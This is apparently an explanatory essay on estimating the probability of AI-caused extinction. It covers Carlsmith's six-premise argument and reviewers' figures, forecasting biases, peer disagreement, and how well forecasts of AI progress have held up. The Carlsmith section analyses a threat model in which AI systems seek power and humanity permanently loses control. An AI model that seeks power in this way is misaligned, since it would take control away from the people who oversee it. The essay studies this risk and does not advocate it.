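A reference class is the set of past cases that someone uses to judge how likely a new case is. Kahneman learned its value while helping to write a school textbook. The team expected to finish in about two years. One member then recalled that around 40% of similar teams had never finished, and that the others had taken seven to ten years. The book took eight years. The team's detailed knowledge of their own project had misled them.

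This works well when people agree on which cases are similar. For AI and extinction they don't, and the choice can produce almost any answer. Consider a rule for estimating from limited experience that goes back to the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. If something has happened s times in n trials, the rule gives the chance that it happens next time as

(s + 1) / (n + 2)

Humans have existed for about 3,000 centuries without going extinct, so the rule gives a chance of 1 in 3,002, or 0.03%, for the next century. If someone instead counts ten inventions that transformed the world, none of which caused extinction, the rule gives a chance of 1 in 12, or 8%, for the eleventh. The second answer is 250 times the first, which happens to be the ratio between the two groups' starting medians in the 2023 debate.

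Neither reference class is convincing. For almost all of those 3,000 centuries, no technology could have killed everyone, and none of the ten inventions could make plans. The number ten is also arbitrary, and a longer list of inventions would give a lower risk. A record of human survival is weaker evidence than it looks, because nobody would be here to examine the record if humans had died out.

*Red-teaming existential risk from AI* recommends dismissing long-range forecasts made with low confidence and concentrating on harms visible today. But the claim that AI almost certainly won't cause extinction is also a long-range forecast, and it needs support too.

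### Carlsmith's six steps

The alternative is to describe how a catastrophe would happen and estimate the probability of each step. The best-known attempt is *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* by Carlsmith (2021), who was then at Open Philanthropy. He considers AI systems that make plans, understand how power would help them carry out those plans, and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or military strategy. He divides the argument that they are dangerous into six premises about the period up to 2070, and gives each a probability, assuming all the earlier ones are true.

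Open Philanthropy also asked other people to review the argument, and Carlsmith published 12 of their responses in *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. The reviewers included Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote AI 2027, and the philosopher David Thorstad. The forecasting company Good Judgment later put the same premises to superforecasters, and Carlsmith (2023) gives their medians in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*.

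| Premise, assuming the earlier ones are true | Carlsmith | Superforecasters | Kokotajlo | Thorstad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People can build such systems at an affordable cost | 65% | 80% | 77% | 75% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% | 90% | 20% |
| Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than attractive ones that will | 40% | 58% | 75% | 0.1% |
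| Some systems in use seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% | 90% | 30% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5% | 95% | 0.5% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% | 98% | 98% |
| **All six multiplied together** | 5% | 0.2% | 44% | 0.00002% |
| **Stated overall probability** | 5% | 1% | 65% | 0.00002% |

Carlsmith's overall figure is the product of his six answers:

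0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05

He raised it to more than 10% in May 2022. The 12 reviewers' overall probabilities ranged from 0.00002% (Thorstad) to above 77% (Nate Soares), a ratio of almost four million.

The four columns give nearly the same probability for the first premise, that people will be able to build such systems. Some reviewers disagreed, including the philosopher David Wallace, who gave it only 10%. But AI has advanced so much since then that the premise now looks much more likely. Even if Carlsmith had been certain of it, his result would have risen only from 5% to 8%.

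The superforecasters were more worried than Carlsmith about the first three premises. Their median estimates for these multiply to 42%, compared with his 21%. For the last three, theirs multiply to 0.5%, compared with his 25%. So they thought dangerous systems were quite likely, but that people would very probably contain the damage. Like the economists and the participants in the 2023 debate, they disagreed with others more about what capable AI would do than about whether it would arrive.

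The last premise is partly a moral claim. Someone who thinks a world run by AI systems could be a good one may accept that humans will lose power but deny that this would be a catastrophe. Carlsmith says this makes him less willing to defer to forecasters on that premise, because their skill is in predicting events.

Carlsmith put little weight on the exact result. It ranged from about 1% to about 40% when he used low and high guesses for every premise, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he was thinking about. He also felt that such specific pictures of the future usually turn out wrong. He noted that his friends and colleagues worried about AI, which probably influenced him in ways he couldn't correct.

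### How a chain of steps can mislead

A detailed story can make an unlikely outcome seem likely. In 1982 Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked some professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations in the following year. They asked others how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would then break off relations. The second group gave higher probabilities, although the second event can't happen without the first. The invasion supplied a reason for the break and made it easier to imagine. Stories about AI catastrophe can have the same effect, because each added detail makes the story more vivid even though it lowers the probability that the whole story will happen.

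Splitting a claim into steps makes people consider each one, but it can make the overall estimate too low. In 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination. He gave Trump a 50% chance at each, or about 2% overall, and Trump won. One surprise doesn't prove that the estimate was wrong, but the method had a clear weakness. A candidate who has survived four stages is probably stronger than expected and should have better than even odds at the fifth. Yudkowsky calls this error the multiple-stage fallacy.

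People are also reluctant to say a step is nearly certain. If ten steps are each 99% likely and a cautious person gives each 90%, the estimate for the whole chain falls from 90% to 35%. A chain also covers only one route to the outcome. Carlsmith points out that AI could cause a catastrophe even if some of his premises were false, so his result is a lower bound on the risk from power-seeking AI.

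His reviewers' answers show signs of this downward pull. Kokotajlo's six answers multiply to 44%, but he gave an overall figure of 65% because he thought the method was biased towards low results. Ben Garfinkel's answers came to 0.4%, which surprised him, because he would have guessed closer to a couple of per cent. The superforecasters' overall median was five times the product of their medians for each step, though part of that gap may arise because the median at each step can come from a different person. The mismatches show that people's answers were inconsistent but not which answer was wrong, and Garfinkel's first guess could have been too high.

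Uncertainty about the steps can also make the average risk much higher than the middle value. Suppose a catastrophe needs two steps, and each is equally likely to have a true probability of 10% or 90%. The overall risk is then 1%, 9%, 9% or 81%, with equal chances. The middle value is 9%, but the average is 25%. In a related argument about AI, Bates's *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* gives a best estimate of 1.6% for the risk of a catastrophe from out-of-control AI, and concludes that the true risk is more likely than not to be below 3%. This helps show how much depends on a few bad possibilities. But somebody who has to act before learning which possibility is real should use the average, which is 25% in the example.

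### Why the same evidence leaves people apart

People with different priors can see the same evidence and stay far apart. Bayes' rule shows how far each of them should move. A person turns their probability into odds and multiplies the odds by how much more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if true / chance of the evidence if false)

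Suppose an incident is five times as likely if AI is going to cause an existential catastrophe than if it isn't. A sceptic who put the probability of catastrophe at 0.1% before the incident (odds of 1 to 999) would move to odds of 5 to 999, or about 0.5%. A concerned person who started at 25% (odds of 1 to 3) would move to odds of 5 to 3, or 62.5%.

Their probabilities still differ by a factor of 125, and the gap has grown from 25 to 62 percentage points. The concerned person has gone from worried to expecting the worst, and may find it hard to believe that the sceptic took the incident seriously, even though the sceptic's estimate rose fivefold.

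More evidence of the same strength would eventually bring them together:

| Independent pieces of evidence | Sceptic | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 25% |
| 1 | 0.5% | 62.5% |
| 3 | 11% | 98% |
| 5 | 76% | 99.9% |

This convergence depends on the pieces of evidence being independent. Five incidents caused by the same faulty test set-up are little more evidence than one. It also depends on both people agreeing how strong each piece is. LeCun attributes the summer's incidents to badly designed enclosures, and people could design enclosures badly whether or not AI is going to cause a catastrophe. Someone who takes that view multiplies their odds of catastrophe by about one for each incident, so their estimate will barely change however many similar incidents occur.

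### Whether policy should use such numbers

If people's answers depend so much on where they start, governments may be better off ignoring them. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue for this in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They say a probability can come from past cases, as insurers use for car accidents, from a well-tested theory, as astronomers use for asteroids, or from personal judgement. Extinction caused by AI has no comparable past cases and no such theory, so only judgement is left. Narayanan and Kapoor think that a number makes this judgement look more scientific than it is. They object only to using these numbers in public policy, because a government has to justify its restrictions to people who don't share its guesses.

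Critics are right that these estimates are less precise than they look. Carlsmith's central estimate could change tenfold with his mood, and rewording a question in the AI Impacts survey doubled the median answer. But a government that leaves AI unregulated because the danger seems far-fetched is also relying on a guess.

Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, adds that these forecasts can't be scored in the usual way. The psychologist Philip Tetlock made forecasting more accountable by having people predict precise outcomes by fixed dates and then waiting to see who was right, which nobody can do for extinction. Harford describes a project in which AI forecasters also predict smaller disasters, starting with those that kill a thousand people or cost a billion pounds. People will be able to check those predictions, but the results may not reveal much about extinction, since many forecasters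 think small AI disasters are likely and enormous ones are not.

Harford also doubts that even an accurate number would help. He describes a mainframe manufacturer whose planners carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power. Their forecast may have been perfectly accurate, but they hadn't considered whether people would want that power in mainframes or in laptops and games consoles. Similarly, a p(doom) of 10% doesn't help a government decide whether to worry more about rogue agents or terrorists. This is a good reason to value Carlsmith's six premises more than the product of their probabilities. Someone who thinks the fourth premise is the weak point can work on catching dangerous systems early, whatever the overall probability is.

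### Belief and plausibility

*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) proposes that we keep using numbers to describe AI risk, but use more of them. Lohn works at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research group. He distinguishes randomness, such as not knowing which side of a die will land face up, from ignorance, such as not knowing what is written on the sides. Probability describes randomness well, but he thinks most of the uncertainty about AI catastrophe is ignorance.

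In his example, someone has seen only three sides of a six-sided die. One has a star and two are blank. How likely is a star on the next roll? Lohn gives three answers:

- **Belief** is the support that the evidence gives to a star. One side out of six certainly has one, so belief is 1/6, or 17%.
- **Plausibility** is what remains after removing the evidence against a star. Two sides certainly don't have one, so plausibility is 4/6, or 67%.
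- **Probability** needs a guess about the hidden sides. If they are like the visible ones, one of them has a star, which makes two in all and a probability of 1/3, or 33%.

The gap between belief and plausibility, here 50 percentage points, measures ignorance. If someone showed the other sides of the die, all three numbers would be the same.

A single probability can hide this gap. Lohn takes the medians of 0.1% and 25% from the 2023 debate and shows that the two groups could, in principle, see equally little evidence for a catastrophe:

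| | Evidence for catastrophe (belief) | Evidence against | Ignorance | Plausibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.05% | 49.95% | 50% | 50.05% | 0.1% |
| Concerned | 0.05% | 0.15% | 99.8% | 99.85% | 25% |

To get the probability, Lohn leaves out the ignorance and divides the evidence for catastrophe by the total evidence on both sides. In this imagined case, the groups disagree only about how much evidence there is that things will go well. If they knew this, they could stop arguing about the case for catastrophe and examine the case for safety. Lohn thinks the real groups probably disagreed about both, but nobody asked them. He recommends that policymakers ask experts how strong the evidence is on each side as well as how likely the event is.

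The extra questions take little effort to ask and are useful, but the calculations have serious problems. Suppose one expert reports 15% certainty of a catastrophe and another reports 20%. If both assign the rest to ignorance, Lohn's method for combining their answers gives a belief of 32%. If both assign the rest to certainty that no catastrophe will occur, the belief is 3% or 4%, depending on which of two standard rules the analyst picks. Lohn acknowledges that the variety of methods and results is an important shortcoming. Experts would also still be guessing, and they would have to guess two numbers instead of one.

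### Decisions imply probabilities

It is also hard to avoid giving a single probability because choices often require one. Someone offered a bet on Lohn's die could refuse it because the odds are too unclear. A government can't refuse in the same way, because doing nothing about AI is itself one of the options. As Carlsmith puts it, people's actions express "bets" about the future even when they make no forecasts.

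Suppose a safety measure costs $10 billion and would halve the chance of an AI disaster that costs $1 trillion. Judged by money alone, it is worthwhile if

probability of the disaster × 0.5 × $1 trillion > $10 billion

which is true whenever the probability is above 2%. An official who rejects the measure because nobody can estimate the risk is acting like someone who puts it below 2%.

The same calculation shows that the official needs only a rough estimate. The decision is the same whether the risk is 10% or 25%, but it would change if the risk were only 0.1%. The larger the possible loss, the lower the risk needed to justify precautions. *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* argues that precautions are justified if there is even a 1% chance of developing, within a decade, technology that humanity might not survive.

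That argument needs limits, because if the possible loss is large enough, almost any frightening story will seem to justify precautions. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that governments don't spend much effort on alien invasions. Precautions can also add dangers, for example by leaving powerful AI in the hands of a few companies. So the argument shows that governments can't do without probabilities altogether, but it doesn't make anyone's p(doom) reliable. Governments can still adopt some measures without settling on a probability, such as fixing insecure software, because these are worth their cost at any of the probabilities in dispute.

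### What to do when an equal disagrees

Someone who still has to settle on a number can consider what other people think. Philosophers call two people epistemic peers if they are equally well informed about a question and equally good at reasoning about it. In an example by David Christensen, two friends each work out in their heads what everyone owes for a restaurant meal. Both are usually right, but this time one gets $43 and the other gets $45. Christensen argued in 2007 that each should become much less sure and think the other's answer about as likely to be right as their own. Adam Elga reached a similar conclusion the same year. On this view, people should move a long way towards the opinion of a peer who disagrees.

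Thomas Kelly objects that this ignores the evidence they started with. Suppose the evidence supports a probability of 20%, and one person correctly says 20% while an equally able colleague misjudges it and says 80%. It seems odd that both should move to 50% when only one of them reasoned badly. Kelly thinks people should go by all their evidence, including both the original facts and the peer's disagreement. The person who judged the facts correctly may then change their estimate less.

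Both views require people to revise their estimates somewhat when peers disagree. Carlsmith had to decide how far to revise his when the superforecasters gave 1%. Scott Alexander similarly asked in *The Extinction Tournament* whether the 2022 tournament should lead him to lower his own estimate of extinction by AI, which had been 33%. Carlsmith changed his estimate only somewhat. He had already allowed for many thoughtful people being less worried than he was, which is a good reason on either view. He also said that the superforecasters' written arguments hadn't persuaded him. Kelly could accept that reason, but Christensen would object. He thinks people must judge a peer's reliability without relying on the reasoning under dispute, since otherwise anybody could dismiss a peer just for disagreeing.

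Elga doubted that people on opposite sides of large, complicated disputes usually see each other as peers. People who disagree about abortion, for instance, also disagree about many related questions, so each side already thinks the other has poor judgement on the subject. The dispute about AI looks similar. Sceptical and concerned people also disagree about economic growth, how hard alignment is and whether long theoretical arguments deserve any weight, so each side thinks the other has repeatedly been wrong.

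But most of those judgements depend on the disputed reasoning, and the independent evidence gives neither side a clear advantage. Superforecasters have a track record on short-range questions, and domain experts know more about the technology, but nobody has had practice or feedback in predicting extinction. Kelly's view offers little practical help either, because someone who reasoned badly feels just as sure as someone who reasoned well. So the two sides are close enough to equals that most of them should probably have moved further towards each other than they did.

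The philosophers don't settle how far each person should move. Averaging estimates of 0.1% and 25% gives about 12.5%. If one person multiplies their odds and the other divides theirs by the same factor, they meet at 1.8%. Better evidence about whose judgement to trust would help more than either formula, and the obvious place to look is how accurate each side's past predictions have been.

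## Forecasts checked against what happened

People have been predicting the arrival of human-level AI since the 1950s. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, studied 95 of these predictions. They found support for the old joke that AI is always 15 to 25 years away, but not for the one that people expect it to arrive just before they die.

Their most striking claim was that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced this to a spreadsheet mistake. The data didn't record who was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently misread a column about how each person arrived at a date, and several people, including Hans Moravec, appeared on both sides of the comparison. Armstrong then sorted the predictions by who had made them, and the groups looked quite different. (AGI, or artificial general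 intelligence, is another name for human-level AI.)

| Group | Predicted AI in 10 to 25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

The table doesn't show who was more accurate. People who expect AGI soon are more likely to work on it, and many of the predicted dates are still in the future.

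Forecasts of narrower achievements are easier to check. In 2016, 352 AI researchers predicted when AI would reach 32 milestones, such as writing high-school essays and folding laundry. Six years later, Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* judged that, overall, the researchers had got the pace "just right". More recent forecasts have mostly predicted slower progress than occurred.

### The tournament's first results

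The participants in the 2022 persuasion tournament gave probabilities for precisely defined outcomes, which allows a stricter test. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute reports how likely each group had thought the actual results on four measures of AI progress:

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
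| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| **Average** | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off. How much this should increase trust in the experts depends on whether the four results count as separate surprises. By Bayes' rule, each result favours the experts' picture of AI progress by the probability the experts gave it divided by the probability the superforecasters gave it, which is between two and four. If they do count separately, multiplying the four ratios gives a factor of about 65. But all four results came from the rapid improvement of language models, and if they are one surprise, the factor is only two to four.

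Both groups made the opposite mistake on climate technology, expecting more progress than occurred. The median expert expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the median superforecaster expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Experts expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the actual amount was 0.01 million. The experts expected more change than the superforecasters in both fields, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate technology. Their better AI forecasts may therefore partly reflect a general expectation of fast progress.

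Across all resolved questions, superforecasters and experts forecasting in their own fields were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that chance could explain. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, at about the 3rd percentile.

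Individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumes nothing will change and one that extends the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median still did not beat trend extrapolation. The rules did well partly because many questions asked about unlikely events that didn't happen. A rule that always predicts no change will get such questions right until one of the events happens, so its success is not evidence that catastrophes are unlikely.

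### Accuracy and beliefs about long-term risk

The Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' accuracy on the resolved short-term questions with their estimates of various risks by 2100. Every correlation was close to zero, and none was statistically significant. Short-term accuracy in this study therefore gives outsiders no reason to favour either the concerned or the sceptical forecasters.

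The study could have detected a strong link but would probably have missed a modest one. With 169 people, chance alone will often produce correlations of up to about 0.15 in either direction. The accuracy scores are also a noisy measure of skill, because they come from only 38 questions, and noise makes a real correlation look smaller:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the scores)

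Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that reflects lasting differences between people rather than luck. Nobody knows how reliable the scores were here, but if reliability was a quarter, a true correlation of 0.3 between skill and worry would show up as 0.15, too small to distinguish from zero in this study. The participants' similar levels of skill also made a link harder to find. One might appear in a study that included many poor forecasters.

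The accuracy scores also combine forecasts about AI with forecasts about bioweapons, nuclear weapons and carbon capture. On the four AI measures alone, the experts were both more accurate and more worried about AI. This gives some support to people who are concerned about AI, but a comparison between two groups can't show that more accurate individuals are also more worried. The groups differ in many other ways, including how much their members know about AI and who chose to join.

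More questions will resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom says by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and experts 9%. These results will test forecasts made eight years ahead, though 2030 is still much nearer than 2100.

### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

People worried about AI have also had their forecasts scored. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers 421 people, mostly readers of an AI newsletter, who made predictions around the end of 2024. Three-quarters of them thought there was more than a 10% chance that machines able to outperform humans at every task would lead to extremely bad outcomes such as extinction.

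| Measure | Starting value | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; 1 is a human expert's score) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (real software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
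| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's biggest problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The survey's respondents forecast benchmark scores well, helped by OpenAI's announcement of its o3 model around the time of the survey. That model had already raised the best score on SWE-Bench Verified to 71.7% and on FrontierMath to 24%. The respondents were much worse at predicting what would happen outside the laboratory. Revenue was almost double their forecast, while public concern barely rose.

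Forecasters who expected machines to surpass humans at everything by 2030 predicted benchmark scores about as accurately as those who expected it later. People can agree about next year's scores and disagree about what those scores mean for the wider economy, so we can't judge who is right about AGI from the accuracy of their benchmark forecasts.

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who had made the biological-anchors forecast, predicted the longest time horizon METR would measure by the end of the year at a 50% success rate. The record was then about five hours, and the long-run trend pointed to slightly less than 20. Cotra chose 24 in case progress had sped up, with a range of 15 to 40. Seven weeks later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called that forecast much too conservative. METR had estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with ten months of the year left.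 The estimate was very uncertain (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 66 hours), but the model had solved 14 of METR's 19 longest tasks at least some of the time. Cotra, who by then worked at METR, now guessed that the horizon would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year.

Cotra also warned in March that METR might struggle to build tasks long enough to measure the models through the end of the year. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. It may therefore be hard to tell which of Cotra's two forecasts was closer.

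The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel forecast a stricter measure, the longest task that AI completes 80% of the time. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that, for the end of the year, the median expert predicted 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, so nearly all the progress the panel expected by December had already happened.

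By then, superforecasters no longer expected slower progress than experts. Their median date for AI completing eight-hour tasks at this success rate was 2028, compared with 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public.

### Who was closest

Benjamin Todd argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and many readers accused him of believing company hype. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared his own and other people's forecasts with what happened over the following 18 months. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, AI experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. Someone who expected the leaders' six-month promises to take six to 18 months would have forecast well.

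The largest errors were about mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve an unsolved problem as important as a Millennium Prize problem was about 2054. The Millennium Prize problems are seven famous questions that each carried a $1 million prize. OpenAI published an AI solution to one of them in September 2026. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving such a problem by December 2027. When Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, predicted such advances in July 2025, the AI critic Gary Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy".

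Todd gives two reasons why he predicted slower progress than occurred. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 he didn't know whether the faster trend would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misjudged how benchmark scores rise. An improvement that takes an AI from 2% to 4% doubles its score, so an equally large improvement from 10% takes it to 20%, not 12%. People who add the same number of points each year will predict too slow a rise until the score is close to 100%.

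Most forecasters, including Todd, were right that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or economic output. Like the results for 2025, this suggests that people are not equally good at predicting AI's abilities and its effects, and the dispute over catastrophe is mainly about effects.

### Forecasts that were too fast

Todd's list is mostly benchmarks, and others have looked at predictions that make AI's promoters look worse. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks 11 prominent public predictions and had settled five by September 2026. Only one of the five came true, the forecast of a mathematics olympiad gold medal by 2025. The four failures were Hinton's prediction that AI would make radiologists obsolete by 2021, Amodei's that AI would write 90% of code by 2025, Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and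 Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025.

Neither list is a fair sample of forecasts. The tracker lists the "loudest" predictions, and bold claims with early deadlines attract more attention and are more likely to fail. Benchmarks have the opposite bias because researchers design them to be hard for current models, and companies then compete to raise their scores. An analysis published by Open Philanthropy found a similar split in an earlier forecasting tournament with cash prizes, where forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated the growth of computation, the number of research papers and, to a lesser extent, economic measures.

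The scenario AI 2027 is a useful test because it made many dated predictions of faster progress than most people expected. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) graded their own work and found that progress on the measurable predictions had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They later revised this to around 75%. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-Bench Verified would reach 85% by mid-2025, but the actual best was 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue was slightly higher than predicted, at about $20 billion a year instead of $18 billion, while its valuation reached $500 billion several months late. Todd points out that the scenario described the course of events its writers thought most likely, which was earlier than their median forecast. By that standard their error was small, and smaller than that of most people who thought the scenario absurd.

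Evidence on the scenario's most important claim, that AI would greatly speed up AI research, has changed within a year. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo judged this speed-up to be behind schedule. In November, METR examined Anthropic from the inside. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement), METR concluded that progress was roughly twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Mowshowitz places this several months ahead of AI 2027. But outsiders can't check much of METR's reasoning. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

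### Whether underestimating AI means underestimating the danger

People who were repeatedly surprised by how capable AI became have some reason to raise their estimates of the risk, because more capable systems can do more damage and fast progress leaves less time to make them safe. In the 2025 survey, for example, respondents underestimated a dangerous capability even though most of them were worried about AI. They gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear danger from "medium" to "high" that year, which it did. Many had doubted that models could give non-experts meaningful help with such weapons.

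But a low estimate of the risk of catastrophe doesn't always depend on expecting slow progress. The sceptics in the 2023 debate expected AI to surpass humans at nearly all economically relevant work by 2100, and the superforecasters who assessed Carlsmith's argument thought dangerous systems quite likely. Both groups still thought an existential catastrophe very unlikely. Evidence that AI is advancing quickly gives such people little reason to change their minds, because they would need evidence that capable systems seek power and that people fail to stop them.

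The expert panel's medians for an AI catastrophe by 2100, 2% after slow progress and 10% after rapid progress, give a rough idea of how much a surprise about capability should matter. Suppose someone accepts both figures, treats these as the only two possibilities, and raises their probability of rapid progress from 20% to 60%:

before: 0.20 × 10% + 0.80 × 2% = 3.6%

after: 0.60 × 10% + 0.40 × 2% = 6.8%

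The risk nearly doubles, which is a large change for a government deciding what to spend on safety, but tiny compared with the 250-fold gap between the two groups' starting medians in 2023. A bigger revision would be reasonable for someone who had, for example, dismissed the danger because they believed language models could never reason, because their reason for dismissing it turned out to be wrong as well as their timeline.

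### AI systems as forecasters

AI now forecasts ordinary events about as well as the best humans, which makes it another possible source of risk estimates. In early 2026, the median superforecaster on the expert panel expected AI to beat the human standard on ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's test of forecasting ability, by 2028. The median expert expected this by 2030. In July 2026 the institute announced that AI had probably matched that standard. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) describes changing his mind about AI forecasters. A year earlier he had argued that they couldn't compete with the best humans on social and political questions, but in August bots held five of the top ten places in the summer Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest. He has worked with a company that makes such bots.

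Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, written before AI systems matched superforecasters on that test, warns against reading too much into the results. The human score comes from a single exercise in 2024, and AI systems answer different questions, so researchers have to adjust the scores for difficulty. Many questions are about weather, sport and share prices, where access to data matters more than judgement. Because many systems take the test, one may also reach the human score by luck. Good Judgment has a financial interest in the result because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but its objections are sound.

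A separate comparison avoids some of these problems by giving humans and bots the same questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters from the prediction site Metaculus beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points per question, a gap statistically indistinguishable from a tie. The gap had been 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Four of the ten professionals still finished above every bot.

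The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (September 2026) introduces a dashboard that regularly asks four leading AI models for the probability of catastrophe and publishes the median. A catastrophe means the death of at least 10% of the world's people, as in the expert panel's survey. The panel's figures below are for a similar question and don't assume any particular pace of progress, unlike its answers for slow and rapid progress.

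| AI-caused catastrophe | Four AI models | Expert panel |
|---|---|---|
| Within 12 months | 0.01% | – |
| By 2030 | 0.47% | 0.3% |
| By 2050 | 6% | 2% |
| By 2100 | 12.3% | 5% |

The models give higher estimates of the risk than the median expert, but their figures for 2050 range from 1.5% for Claude Opus 5 to 7.5% for GPT-6 Astra. The four estimates are also not independent, because two of the models come from OpenAI and two from Anthropic. All four have probably learned from the same human arguments about AI risk, including published estimates of p(doom), so their median may partly reflect the views of people who write about the subject.

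Their record on AI is also poor. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, calls AI a forecasting anomaly because methods that work elsewhere keep underestimating its progress. In the summer of 2026, the best human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year. OpenAI published an AI solution to one in September.

Questions about risk are often conditional, meaning they concern how likely a catastrophe is if something else happens first. When the institute tested AI systems about a year earlier, they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Researchers there told Alexander that AI was still worse at conditional questions than top superforecasters. The dashboard depends on AI models' answers to such questions. The models' estimates of the risk of catastrophe by 2030 are 1.42 times as high on the assumption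 that AI in six months will be more capable than they forecast.

Even a perfect conditional forecast wouldn't show that greater capability causes the extra risk. Very capable models might be more likely in a world where companies are racing and governments have relaxed their rules, and those conditions could be dangerous in themselves. A government deciding whether to slow AI development needs to separate these causes. The institute is studying whether AI can do this in the strategy game *Freeciv*, where researchers can load a saved game, change one thing and see what happens. Success there would be encouraging, but unlike the real world, a game has fixed rules and researchers can replay it.

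Forecasts of catastrophe itself will get almost no feedback. Suppose one forecaster says every year that the chance of an AI catastrophe in the next 12 months is 0.01%, and another says it is 0.1%. Each year without a catastrophe favours the lower forecast, but only by a factor of 0.9999 / 0.999, or about 1.0009. After a hundred such years, the combined factor would be only about 1.09.

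## Experiments on predicting what an AI can do

Anyone can check a guess about what an existing AI system can do, unlike a forecast of extinction. People often make such guesses by generalising from one result to other tasks. Someone who watches a chatbot solve a physics problem may trust it with a tax return, while someone who sees it miscount the letters in a word may stop using it for anything. This kind of generalising usually works when judging humans, since someone who can do university physics can almost certainly do primary-school arithmetic. Several experiments have tested how well it works for AI.

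### From one answer to the next

When people see an AI's answer to one question, they form a belief about whether it will answer another question correctly. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) named this inference the "human generalization function" in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*

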